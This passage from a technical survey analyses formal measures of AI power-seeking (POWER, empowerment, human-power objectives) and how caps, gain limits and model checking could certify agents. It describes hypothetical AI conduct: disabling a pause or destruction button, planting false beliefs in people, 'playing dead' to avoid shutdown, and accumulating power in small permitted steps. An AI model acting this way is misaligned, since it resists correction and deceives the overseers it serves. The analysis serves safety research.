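where $\gamma_r$ is the AI's discount rate, and a larger $\eta$ gives more weight to periods in which people have little power. Long-term aggregate power is $-\log_2 D(s)$. This is the same objective as in the 2025 paper, but the 2026 paper derives it from axioms.

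An AI could maximise this quantity or treat it as a constraint while it does other work. One version of the constraint permits an action if the expected $D$ after it is no higher than it would be if aggregate power stayed at its present level for ever. For one person with 1 bit, $\xi = \eta = 1$ and $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the limit is $0.5/0.1 = 5$. Leaving the person with 0 bits for ever gives $D = 10$, so the constraint forbids it. Leaving them with 0 bits for one step and 2 bits from then on gives 3.25, so the constraint allows it. The AI may therefore leave someone temporarily with no choice if it predicts a large enough gain later. Heitzig and Potham also warn that a rule against any decline in long-term power might be impossible to satisfy.

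### How such an AI would behave

Heitzig and Potham mostly consider an AI that prefers actions with higher long-term human power but doesn't fully maximise it. They choose this "soft" version because the AI's model may be wrong and because their formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

They expect several benefits, including that the AI would not overwhelm people with options. Suppose a person choosing from a menu sometimes picks the wrong item, and is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely to pick the intended item as any particular other one. With $\zeta = 2$, individual power is highest at about six options, whereas empowerment always increases with the length of the menu.

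| Options | Chance of picking the intended one | Individual power | Empowerment, assuming no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.6 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.1 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 50 | 13% | −0.2 bits | 5.6 bits |

The AI would also ask for confirmation. If people give the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay discounts the outcome by 1 per cent, asking once raises the discounted chance of the right outcome from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, so the AI would ask once and then obey. It would make binding commitments too, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

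The AI in Heitzig and Potham's model may, however, prevent people from switching it off. A working pause button gives the person one more choice, worth 1 bit, but the AI can't help while paused. The AI will usually keep the pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because destruction would end its help permanently. In their numerical example, where the AI's help is worth 10 bits and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, it disables even the pause button if it expects the person to pause it in more than about one step in eleven.

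That threshold seems too high. In the proof, disempowerment is a negative power of the number of bits, but in the objective it shrinks exponentially with each bit. Using the objective's formula in the same model, with $\xi = \eta = 1$, lowers the threshold to about one step in 1,000. The AI would accept less pausing the more people rely on it.

Heitzig and Potham list other effects that may be unwelcome. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would lead them into conflict or poor coordination. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example through research findings that only it can understand, and setting a minimum for human power does not prevent this.

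They leave open whether such effects are undesirable, since the AI would cause them only when doing so raises human power as the formula measures it. That defence is weak if the formula misses important aspects of power, a possibility they give as their reason for not maximising it fully. They suggest penalising the AI when people's beliefs about each other differ from its model of human behaviour. They also suggest making it plan for its own possible failure, so that people don't become too dependent on it. These predictions come from small theoretical models and, for false beliefs and the AI's own power, from informal reasoning rather than experiments.

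### The need for a model of people

Assuming that every goal is pursued perfectly is safe when limiting a machine's power, but not when guaranteeing people a minimum level of power, because it can overstate what they are able to do. Suppose a machine changes the code on someone's door to one of 1,000 possibilities and tells nobody. If the model includes the code in the state and assumes that the person sees the full state, the best policy is to type the right code. The person then seems to have lost nothing, although their actual chance of getting in on the first try is one in 1,000.

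Allowing for every possible human behaviour doesn't work either, because that includes a person who never touches the keypad, whose chance of opening the door is 0 even if the machine has done nothing. The verifier therefore needs a reliable minimum for how often people succeed when they pursue a goal. That minimum has to come from evidence about people, since the environment's physical dynamics don't determine it.

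In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham model people as following habits and social norms part of the time. Otherwise, people tend to choose actions that serve their goals, and a parameter sets how reliably they do so. Heitzig and Potham also assume that people expect the AI to take the worst action it has not promised to avoid. They don't consider this last assumption realistic, but include it to give the AI a reason to make commitments. That may be sensible in a training objective, but a lower bound calculated from the model might not hold for real people.

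People also change their behaviour in response to the machine, which the bystanders in the grid experiments could not do. Heitzig and Potham warn that if the AI learns its own model of people, faults in training could lead to "wishful thinking", a convenient but inaccurate model in which people appear more capable than they are. Near-duplicates in the list of human goals can also distort the result, as with the lamp colours. Finally, the verifier has to know whom the machine affects and what each of them can do, which Yang and colleagues consider potentially unrealistic for an assistant with several bystanders.

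## Turning a power measure into a requirement on an agent

POWER and empowerment assign numbers to situations, but a certificate has to be about an agent. The claim that an agent "does not seek power" can mean that it never has much power, that it never acts in ways that bring it more, or that it has no motive to gain more. An agent can meet one of these conditions and violate the others.

### A cap, a gain limit and the absence of a motive

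Let $m(s)$ be the value of a power measure in state $s$, and let $\text{Reach}(\pi)$ contain every state that an agent with policy $\pi$ has some chance of entering. A cap keeps the measure at or below a threshold $c$ wherever the agent goes:

$$m(s) \le c \quad \text{for every } s \in \text{Reach}(\pi).$$

A gain limit compares the agent's action with a reference action $\varnothing$. The agent's action may lead, on average, to at most $\delta$ more power than the reference action would:

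$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,\pi(s))}[m(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,\varnothing)}[m(s')] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } s \in \text{Reach}(\pi).$$

With $\delta = 0$ this is a no-gain rule.

Neither formula expresses whether the agent has a motive to seek power, because that concerns why it acts. An agent whose goals favour control of the Server room satisfies a cap of 0.7 if someone has locked it in the Office. A maintenance agent with no interest in power breaks the same cap if it enters the Server room to replace a disk on its operators' instructions.

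### How a cap becomes a question about reachable states

POWER and empowerment depend on a state and its environment, not on the network that a verifier wants to certify. The verifier can therefore label every state whose POWER or empowerment exceeds $c$ as "high" before looking at any network. The network then matters only because it determines which states the agent enters.

Researchers already have tools for such questions. As Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, explains, a policy fixes the action in every state and so turns an MDP into a Markov chain, in which only chance remains. A model checker is a program that computes the probability of an event from the whole chain instead of estimating it from simulated runs. In Gross's example, the event is a robot's collision. For a cap, it is entering a high state:

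$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{the agent ever enters a high state}) = 0.$$

A requirement can also allow a small probability of entering the Server room, but the limit has to suit the number of runs. An agent that heads for the Office and slips into the Server room in 1 per cent of runs meets a limit of 0.01, but over 100 independent runs it has a 63 per cent chance of entering the Server room at least once.

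A model checker can also compute the highest probability with which any policy could reach a state above the 0.7 cap. No policy can reach such a state from the Office, so any network placed there satisfies the cap. At least one policy is certain to enter the Server room from the fork, so the verifier has to examine the particular network placed there.

That examination can be done without the network's weights. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, started from the initial state, asked a language model for an action, added the states that this action could lead to, and repeated this for each new state. The result covers the whole system, including the text that describes each state to the model and the program that extracts an action from its answer. The method assumes that the model always gives the same answer to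 the same prompt and has no memory beyond the current state.

They tested five small models on a slippery 4-by-4 grid with holes. Four models fell into a hole with probability at least 0.96. The fifth never fell, but it visited only four states, too few to reach the goal, since the shortest route passes through seven. Neither a requirement to avoid certain states nor a cap on power ensures that the agent does its job.

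This kind of check is needed because an agent can act well in nearly every state and still violate a safety requirement. In one of Gross's experiments, a language model edited the weights of a small policy network until the network chose an optimal action in 98.4 per cent of the states in a dataset. After the edits, the network violated a safety requirement about fuel reserves that it had met before.

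### The cap at the fork

With uniform rewards and $\gamma$ close to 1, a POWER cap of 0.7 allows Off (1/2) and the Office (2/3) and forbids the Server room (4/5). A developer might want this ranking. But the fork has a POWER of 8/9, so an agent that starts there violates the cap before it acts.

Raising the cap to 8/9 would make the fork acceptable, but it would also allow the Server room. Exempting the starting state would force the agent to leave immediately, because waiting would put it at the fork again one step later. Locking the Server room doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent could still wait, go to Off, or reach O1 or O2. Those four long-run options give a POWER of 4/5, and the cap allows only two options.

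Empowerment has the same problem. A cap of 1 bit on one-step empowerment allows Off and the Office but forbids both the Server room and the fork, which have 2 bits each.

A cap can include exceptions for approved work. Gross describes an "until" operator, which could require the agent to avoid high states until a person approves. The standard form of this property also requires that approval eventually come, so an agent that waits forever without it would violate the property. A simpler method is to record approval as part of the state and label only unapproved high states as forbidden.

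### Which reference action to use

A limit on power gain doesn't penalise an agent for starting in a strong position, but whether the agent meets the limit depends on the reference action, just as AUP's penalty depends on its baseline.

| First move | POWER afterwards | Cap of 0.7 | No gain over waiting | No gain over being switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8/9 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
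| Server room | 4/5 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Office | 2/3 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Off | 1/2 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A no-gain rule that uses waiting as its baseline allows every move. If the baseline is being switched off, the rule forbids waiting and entering either room, so the agent can't do anything useful.

A tolerance $\delta$ can soften the stricter rule. With $\delta = 0.2$, the agent may enter the Office, which has 0.17 more POWER than Off, but not the Server room, which has 0.30 more. Since Off always has a POWER of 1/2 under uniform rewards, this rule is the same as capping expected POWER after the next move at 0.7. The designer therefore still has to choose a cap when shutdown is the reference.

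Because the formula averages over outcomes, it can also permit a dangerous action. An action that leads to the forbidden Server room half the time and to Off the other half leaves the agent with an expected POWER of 0.65, so it passes the rule with $\delta = 0.2$.

A designer could instead compare each state with the one the agent would have reached by doing nothing from the start. Turner studies an agent that learns its real goal only later, with a fixed probability $p$ at each step. He proves that its best behaviour in the meantime maximises an ordinary reward plus

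$$\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\text{average optimal value now} - \text{average optimal value under inaction}\right).$$

The agent can't affect the second average, so the choice of inaction policy doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The first average rewards the agent for having more power, since more power prepares it for whatever goal it later receives. This agent should therefore increase the same difference that would signal a violation under a gain limit.

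### Small gains that add up

A gain limit applies to each step separately, so an agent allowed to gain 0.01 of power per step can gain 0.5 over 50 steps. Under uniformly distributed rewards, that is the full difference between the power of an agent with no choices, 1/2, and the theoretical maximum of 1.

For POWER, a limit this small may not forbid anything at all. Whatever the agent's goal, one of its options in state $s$ is to take action $a$ first and then pursue the goal from the next state $s'$. POWER in $s$ therefore already includes most of what $a$ makes possible:

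$$\text{POWER}(s) \ge (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s')] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\text{POWER}(s')].$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{POWER}(s')] - \text{POWER}(s) \le 1-\gamma.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, no action can raise expected POWER by more than 0.01. Turner and colleagues proved a bound of this size on both rises and falls for moves that the agent can reverse, but the bound on rises also holds for irreversible moves. If waiting leaves the agent in its current state, a rule that no action may raise expected POWER by more than 0.01 compared with waiting permits every action in every environment.

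Applying the same inequality repeatedly limits the total rise. With uniform rewards and $\gamma = 0.99$, expected POWER can rise by at most about 0.2 in 50 steps, so the agent can't use the full allowance of 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the maximum rise over 50 steps is almost 0.5. A single action at this $\gamma$ can raise POWER by up to 0.05, so a limit of 0.01 would at least exclude some actions.

Empowerment has a different weakness. Suppose an agent has 100 distinguishable options and can add one more at each step. The first addition raises one-step empowerment by $\log_2(101/100)$, or about 0.014 bits, and each later one raises it by less. A limit of 0.015 bits on the increase per step would let the agent keep adding options indefinitely.

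One remedy is to limit the total gain since the start to a budget $B$, so that $m(s) \le m(s_0) + B$ in every reachable state. This is again a cap, with a threshold that depends on the starting state. At the fork, it allows every move even when $B = 0$.

### One button

Neither a cap nor a no-gain rule accounts for how harmful an outcome is. The earlier case of a catastrophic O1 showed this for a cap. For a no-gain rule, suppose a room with a single button replaces the Office. Pressing the button causes a catastrophe, and leaving it alone changes nothing. Both outcomes are permanent, so the room has a POWER of 2/3 and an empowerment of 1 bit, the same as the Office.

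The room therefore satisfies a cap of 0.7. Pressing the button causes the catastrophe but also passes a no-gain rule, whether the rule compares it with leaving the button alone or with being switched off, because POWER is 1/2 in all three cases.

A developer who knows about the button can use a model checker, without a power measure, to bound the probability of reaching the catastrophe. If nobody has listed the catastrophe, both methods miss it.

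### What power-seeking actions reveal about motive

An agent that repeatedly chooses the action that leads to more power may not want power. The earlier example from Turner and colleagues shows why, since the action that leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal for only a third of goals.

A simple layout produces these numbers. Going north leads to room A, where the agent can stay or walk on to room B. Going north-east leads directly to B, where the agent can stay or walk on to room C, which it cannot leave. The agent can end up in any of the three rooms from A, but only in B or C from B. If B or C has the highest reward, going through A wastes a step. Going north is best only if A has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time.

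Every optimal agent that goes north in this layout stays in A and never uses the additional options, so it takes the more power-seeking action without any motive to gain power. A verifier that inferred such a motive from the action would be wrong about every one of these agents.

A verifier that checks only the Markov chain can't correct this mistake. The chain fully characterises a policy's observable behaviour, as *COOL-MC* (2026) notes in a study of bridge maintenance, but it doesn't include the reasons for that behaviour. The verifier therefore gives the same verdict on two agents that make the same moves for different reasons.

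One could instead change the environment and see whether the agent's choice changes. Suppose an agent at the fork enters the Server room. If removing S1, S2 and S4 together doesn't change this choice, but removing S3 does, the agent was probably pursuing S3 rather than a wide range of options. This test requires observing the agent's behaviour in several environments, and the agent has to know about each change.

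But an agent that wants only S3 and gathers resources as a means to it would pass the test, and this is the kind of agent that instrumental convergence describes. To exclude it, a requirement would have to forbid seeking power as a means as well as an end, but almost any useful action is a means to something.

Tarsney points out that an agent that maximises expected utility might still be averse to seeking power, because its preferences could concern its own actions as well as their outcomes. Such an aversion would be valuable, but without information about the agent, he considers it as likely as an attraction to power. Evidence for it would have to come from the agent's training or internal workings, because $m$ contains neither.

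### Whether a safe agent stays safe after small changes

A certificate for one environment and one policy has limited use if a slight change to either invalidates it. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study this problem in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, for a narrower property than a limit on POWER. They count an agent as not seeking power if it eventually enters a set of safe states that it can't leave, such as shutdown. At the fork, an agent that settles in O1 fails this test, although it satisfies a cap of 0.7 from its second step onwards. An agent that waits 1,000 steps and then goes to Off passes.

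Their theorems concern small changes to the environment and cover two kinds of policy. The first kind is nearly optimal for a known reward function. Suppose every policy whose value is less than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum reaches shutdown within $N$ steps on average. Then, in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy whose value is less than $\varepsilon/2$ below the optimum reaches shutdown within $N+1$ steps on average. Two environments are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other with nearly the same rewards and nearly the same consequences for each action.

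This guarantee still applies if further training changes the policy, as long as the policy stays within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal for the same reward function. It does not cover an agent that has learned a different goal from the one its designers specified.

The theorem also requires that no other state closely resemble shutdown. Suppose we replace Off in the fork with a sleep mode in which the agent earns a tiny reward and has a one-in-a-million chance per step of returning to the fork. The new environment is almost identical to the old one by this measure of similarity, but the agent never shuts down in it. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and prove that arbitrarily small changes can cause it.

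The second kind of policy is a fixed network whose action probabilities change only gradually as its input changes, which they argue includes language models. Each state contains an embedding, the list of numbers that represents an input inside the network. For small enough changes, the probability of reaching shutdown falls by at most the size of the change multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|,$$

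where $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states. The number $\lambda$ describes how slowly the agent leaves the states from which it can still reach shutdown. If it has a 10 per cent chance of shutting down at every step, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and with one safe state the factor is 110. A change of size 0.001 then lowers the probability of shutdown by at most 0.11. If the chance per step is 1 per cent, the factor is 10,100 and the bound on the fall is 10.1, which is useless for a probability.

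The size of a change also grows with the number of states. With a million states and a network sensitivity of 1, shifting the embeddings by a combined total of one millionth counts as a change of 0.5. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to matter in practice. They also expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because a more capable model can better distinguish tests from real use, and its representations of the two will differ more.

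The second theorem applies only to a fixed network, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a trained network's weights. Gunter and colleagues suggest extending their approach to fine-tuned language models in future work.

Eventual shutdown is also a weak form of safety, as they point out, because an agent may resist shutdown and do harm first. Giving every action a one-in-1,000 chance of causing shutdown would make any agent shut down after at most 1,000 steps on average, whatever it does before then.

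Neither theorem covers a cap on POWER, and a strict cap is easy to violate. If a faulty lock gives an agent in the Office a one-in-a-million chance of ending up in the Server room, a high state becomes reachable and the agent violates the cap. The same fault would barely matter if the requirement instead limited the probability of entering high states.

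## Computing sound upper bounds from a model of the environment

To enforce a cap, a verifier has to decide whether the measure exceeds the threshold in each state, which requires a sound upper bound. Suppose at first that the dynamics model is correct and complete. Computing POWER, attainable utility and individual power is then a matter of planning, or finding the best policy for a given goal, while empowerment requires a different calculation.

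### Sampling goals for POWER

The simplest method for POWER is to average the optimal values of sampled reward functions. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the normalised optimal value that Turner and colleagues average, and for $n$ independent samples

$$\Pr\left(|\text{average} - \text{POWER}| \ge \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

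Keeping the error at one state below 0.01 with a failure probability of one in a million takes $\ln(2{,}000{,}000)/(2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 72,500 samples, regardless of the number of states. The same samples can be used for every state, because solving the problem for one reward function gives the optimal value in all of them. Keeping the errors at a million states all below 0.01, with the same overall failure probability, therefore takes only about twice as many samples, or 141,600.

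Planning therefore takes most of the computation. With a million states, ten actions per state and ten possible next states per action, one sweep through the model takes 100 million multiplications. At $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 sweeps bring the normalised value within 0.01 of the optimum, so planning for 72,500 goals takes about $3 \times 10^{15}$ multiplications, which is feasible on a modern computer.

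Adding 0.01 to the sample average gives a number with at most a one-in-a-million chance of being too low. Strictly, this is not a sound upper bound, although most people would accept the risk. They should not accept it if the developer draws the samples, because the developer could redraw them until the average fell below the cap.

A verifier can also compute a bound that does not depend on chance. Optimal value is convex in the rewards because it is the maximum, over policies, of functions that are linear in the rewards. Replacing each uniform reward with a fair coin flip between 0 and 1 therefore cannot lower the average optimal value. The fork example has ten states, so there are only 1,024 such reward functions, and a verifier can solve the planning problem for all of them. But the bound is loose. At the fork, with $\gamma$ close to 1, it is 255/256 instead of 8/9. The number of reward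 functions also doubles with each additional state.

### A certificate for one goal

Planning software can contain errors too. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) lists four sources: ordinary bugs, algorithms that nobody has noticed are unsound, rounding, and faults in third-party tools. It proposes having the software produce a certificate, a list of numbers that a much simpler program can check.

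Their certificates cover the probability of reaching a target and the total reward without discounting, but the same idea works for discounted reward. Let $v$ assign a number to every state, and suppose that for every state $s$ and every action $a$

$$v(s) \ge R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Then $v(s)$ is at least the optimal value of $s$. Under any policy, the inequality implies that $v(s)$ is at least the present reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected $v$ one step later. Applying it again to that later $v$ shows that $v(s)$ is at least the expected discounted sum of the first two rewards plus $\gamma^2$ times the expected $v$ two steps later, and so on. The remainder shrinks to zero, so $v(s)$ is at least the expected discounted sum of all rewards. This holds for every policy, including the best one.

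For the goal that rewards only S3, the optimal values at $\gamma = 0.9$ (10 in S3, 9 in the Server room, 8.1 at the fork and 0 elsewhere) pass the check. Raising the fork's number to 9 gives a looser bound that also passes. Lowering it to 8 makes the list fail, because entering the Server room from the fork is worth $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. The check can also reject a list whose numbers are all true bounds. For example, raising the Server room's number to 9.5 and leaving the fork at 8.1 makes the list fail, because the fork's number must then be at least $0.9 \times 9.5 = 8.55$.

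A solver can start from a certificate and improve it. If no reward exceeds 1, it can first set every $v(s)$ to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which always satisfies the inequality. Each sweep then replaces $v(s)$ with the largest right-hand side of the inequality over all actions. This never raises a value, and the new values also satisfy the inequality, so the solver can stop at any time and still have a sound bound.

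This is true of exact arithmetic, but Chatterjee and colleagues found that ordinary rounding usually breaks such certificates. It helps to round every result upwards when computing an upper bound, and to move only part of the way to the new value at each sweep. The final check uses exact fractions, and they proved their checker correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their certificates also exposed bugs in their own solver while they were writing it. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) verifies the solver instead, including its rounding.

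If a list fails because the right-hand side exceeds $v(s)$ in some states, but by at most $\epsilon$ in any state, adding $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to every number makes it pass. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this raises the bound on optimal value by $100\epsilon$, but the bound on POWER by only about $\epsilon$, because POWER multiplies values by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. Any list can yield a proof this way, even a guess, provided someone has bounded the excess in every state and not only in a sample.

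### Differences between values

AUP needs the same calculation for each auxiliary reward, but with bounds on both sides. If an action's attainable utility lies between $L_a$ and $U_a$, and the baseline's lies between $L_\varnothing$ and $U_\varnothing$, the verifier can prove only that

$$\left|Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)\right| \le \max\left(U_a - L_\varnothing,\; U_\varnothing - L_a\right).$$

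In the off-switch example, the attainable utility was 250 after disabling the switch and 249 after doing nothing, so the penalty was 1. If the verifier can compute each value only to within 1, the lowest upper bound it can prove on the penalty is 3. An error of less than half a per cent in each value therefore makes the bound three times the actual penalty. The errors must be small compared with the difference between the two values, which takes many more sweeps than proving a cap on POWER does.

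A lower bound on optimal value needs only one policy that achieves it. The certificate lists an action for every state and reverses the inequality for that action alone. Discounting makes this check sound. Without discounting, the check can accept a false claim, such as that an agent in Off will reach S3 with probability 1. Off leads only to Off, so the check compares the claimed value with itself and passes. Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this by requiring a second list that bounds the distance to the target, and no finite number works for Off. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the false claim fails without the second list, because no positive number is less than or equal to 0.9 times itself.

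Capping a machine's individual power requires an upper bound on its chance of achieving each goal. That chance, under the best policy, is a maximal reachability probability, which the certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues cover directly. Individual power rises with each of these chances, so bounding them all bounds it too. A lower bound on people's power is harder to compute because it depends on how they behave. In small environments where no state recurs, Heitzig and Potham can work backwards from the end. Where states recur, the equations of their 2025 model may have several solutions, because people's choices and prospects depend on each other. A verifier would then have to bound the lowest solution.

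### Bracketing empowerment

The standard method for computing empowerment is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut developed independently in the 1970s. Let $w(s \mid a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to result $s$. The algorithm starts by giving all actions the same probability $p(a)$ and then repeats three steps.

1. Compute how often each result occurs overall: $q(s) = \sum_a p(a)\, w(s \mid a)$.
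2. Compute how distinctive each action's results are: $D(a) = \sum_s w(s \mid a) \log_2 \frac{w(s \mid a)}{q(s)}$.
3. Multiply each $p(a)$ by $2^{D(a)}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Each update shifts probability from actions whose results resemble the average to actions with distinctive results. Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, recall a proof that $\log_2(m)/\epsilon$ updates are enough for $m$ actions and an error of $\epsilon$ bits. For ten actions and an error of 0.01 bits, about 330 updates are enough. They also derive a much smaller upper bound, proportional to $\log(\log(m)/\epsilon)$ for any fixed error.

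The algorithm approaches the capacity from below, so stopping early gives a figure that is too low. A verifier needs the dual bound. *Capacity of Finite-State Channels with Delayed Feedback* (2023) states that any guessed distribution $q$ over results yields an upper bound, and that the bound is exact if the guess matches the results of the best input:

$$C \le \max_a \sum_s w(s \mid a) \log_2 \frac{w(s \mid a)}{q(s)}.$$

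For any way of choosing actions, the average of the sum on the right equals the mutual information plus a term that measures how far the guess is from the true distribution of results. That term is never negative, so the average is at least the mutual information. The maximum is at least the average, which proves the bound.

Suppose an agent can either wait, which leaves it where it is, or try a jammed door, which opens half the time. The algorithm produces a new guess at every update, along with a lower and an upper bound.

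| Updates | Probability of trying the door | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.311 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.317 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.320 | 0.359 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.3219 | 0.3228 |

The true capacity is $\log_2 1.25$, or about 0.3219 bits, so this agent violates a cap of 0.32 bits. Anyone who stopped after one update and relied on the lower bound would have wrongly approved the agent. The upper bound is valid even for a poor guess at how likely each result is, but it may be loose. Guessing that both results are equally likely gives an upper bound of 1 bit, which is too high to show that the agent meets a cap of 0.4 bits.

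### Empowerment over many steps

Over several steps, each input is a sequence of actions, so 10 actions and 20 steps give $10^{20}$ possible inputs. Fasoulakis and colleagues note that each update takes time proportional to the number of inputs times the number of results. If the results are 1,000 possible final states and a computer processes a billion table entries per second, one update would take about three million years.

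A verifier can often bound capacity by counting the possible final states instead of listing the action sequences. Capacity never exceeds the base-2 logarithm of that count, and counting the states an agent could occupy after 20 steps takes only 20 passes through the model. In a deterministic environment, this logarithm equals the capacity. With noise, it can be far too high, because a state that the agent enters by accident once in a billion runs counts as much as one it can choose.

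Closed-loop empowerment over the whole trajectory offers another route. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* points out that this version is never smaller than the open-loop version or the version that looks only at the final state, so an upper bound on it covers all three. It is also easier to bound if the model includes the full state. For each state $s$ and number of remaining steps $k$, guess a distribution $q_k(s' \mid s)$ over next states. Then set $U_0 = 0$ and work backwards:

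$$U_k(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[\log_2 \frac{T(s' \mid s,a)}{q_k(s' \mid s)} + U_{k-1}(s')\right].$$

This is an ordinary planning problem in which the reward for an action is the distinctiveness of its results. $U_k(s)$ is a sound upper bound for any set of guesses, and computing it for 20 steps takes 20 passes. *The Duality Upper Bound for Finite-State Channels with Feedback* (2024) uses the same approach for communication channels with memory, where computing the bound also becomes a matter of solving an MDP with finitely many states.

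Counting trajectories inflates the bound. At the fork, the best guesses give $\log_2 137$, or about 7.1 bits over 20 steps, because the agent can leave at different times. Looking only at the final state gives 3.3 bits. A cap of 5 bits on final-state empowerment would therefore hold, but this method could not prove it.

The capacity of a channel with a hidden internal state is harder still to bound. In the trapdoor channel, a box contains one labelled ball, the sender adds another, and one of the two falls out at random. Huleihel, Sabag and colleagues (2019), in *Computable Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Finite-State Channels*, used the dual bound to lower the best known upper bound on its capacity from 0.661 to 0.584 bits per use. The best known lower bound was 0.572. The new upper bound is enough to prove that the capacity is within a limit of 0.6 bits, which the older one was not, but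 even with only two symbols, these bounds can't settle whether it is within a limit of 0.58.

For robots and other systems that move continuously, researchers often use a linear approximation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* computes how the system would evolve without control and treats actions as small disturbances of that path. It keeps only the linear part of their effect, adds normally distributed sensor noise, and limits the average strength of the actions. The water-filling algorithm then finds the capacity by giving most of the available strength to the directions in which the agent has the most influence. The calculation is fast because a single matrix replaces the list of action sequences.

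However, the approximation is not an upper bound. Suppose a button responds only to a firm press. Small disturbances around "no press" have no effect, so the matrix contains only zeros and the approximation gives 0 bits. But the agent can choose whether to press the button firmly, which gives it one bit of control. Safety mechanisms often have guards and thresholds that ignore light contact, so the approximation may fail in the cases where a verifier needs it.

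### How hard the planning is

How long planning takes depends on how the model is written down. If the model lists every state, as in the example with a million states, planning takes time polynomial in the size of the list. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves this and related results.

Most realistic models have too many states to list. A hundred on/off switches have about $10^{30}$ joint settings, although a page of rules can describe how each switch works. Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, proved that planning from such compact descriptions is complete for exponential time, so every algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, though particular models may be easy. A short formula can define a certificate $v(s)$ without listing its value in each state, but someone must then prove the inequality for all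 $10^{30}$ states at once. The simplest such formula, $1/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere, satisfies the inequality in every model, so it gives no useful information about any particular one.

In the third case, the agent sees only part of the state. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such an agent has a policy that beats a given threshold over an unlimited horizon.

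Discounting makes this less of an obstacle to a verifier, because distant rewards hardly matter. At $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards after the first 1,000 steps carry less than 0.005 per cent of the total weight, so a long enough finite horizon approximates optimal value to any desired accuracy. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed, however, that even a limited horizon is hard when the agent sees only part of the state. To avoid this difficulty, the verifier can let the agent in the model see the full state. More information never lowers optimal value, so the result is a sound upper bound, and computing it is an ordinary planning problem again. But the bound can be very loose. If no screen shows the code for the door with 1,000 possible codes, the bound on the chance of opening it on the first try is 100 per cent, while the true chance is 0.1 per cent.

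### When the probabilities are slightly wrong

All these bounds apply to the model. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most $\delta$ in total variation, meaning that no event's probability is off by more than $\delta$. Then, for any policy, one can pair runs of the model with runs of the real environment so that they agree for $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^t$, the same figure as in the guarantee of Dalrymple and colleagues. This is at least $1 - t\delta$.

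While they agree, they produce the same rewards. Once they differ, their rewards can differ by at most 1. POWER gives the reward at step $t$ a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$, so the error in POWER is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}\, t\delta = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 1, which rules nothing out. But the sum overcounts, since at step 200 it allows for a disagreement probability of 200 per cent. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, keep $(1-\delta)^t$ instead. For POWER, their result becomes

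$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta}.$$

| Error per step, δ | Discount rate, γ | Linear bound on the error in POWER | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.092 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 10 | 0.91 |

For uniform rewards, an error of 0.50 is hardly better than an error of 1, because every state's POWER lies between 0.5 and 1. To keep the error below 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$, the model would have to be accurate to about one part in 10,000 for every action in every state.

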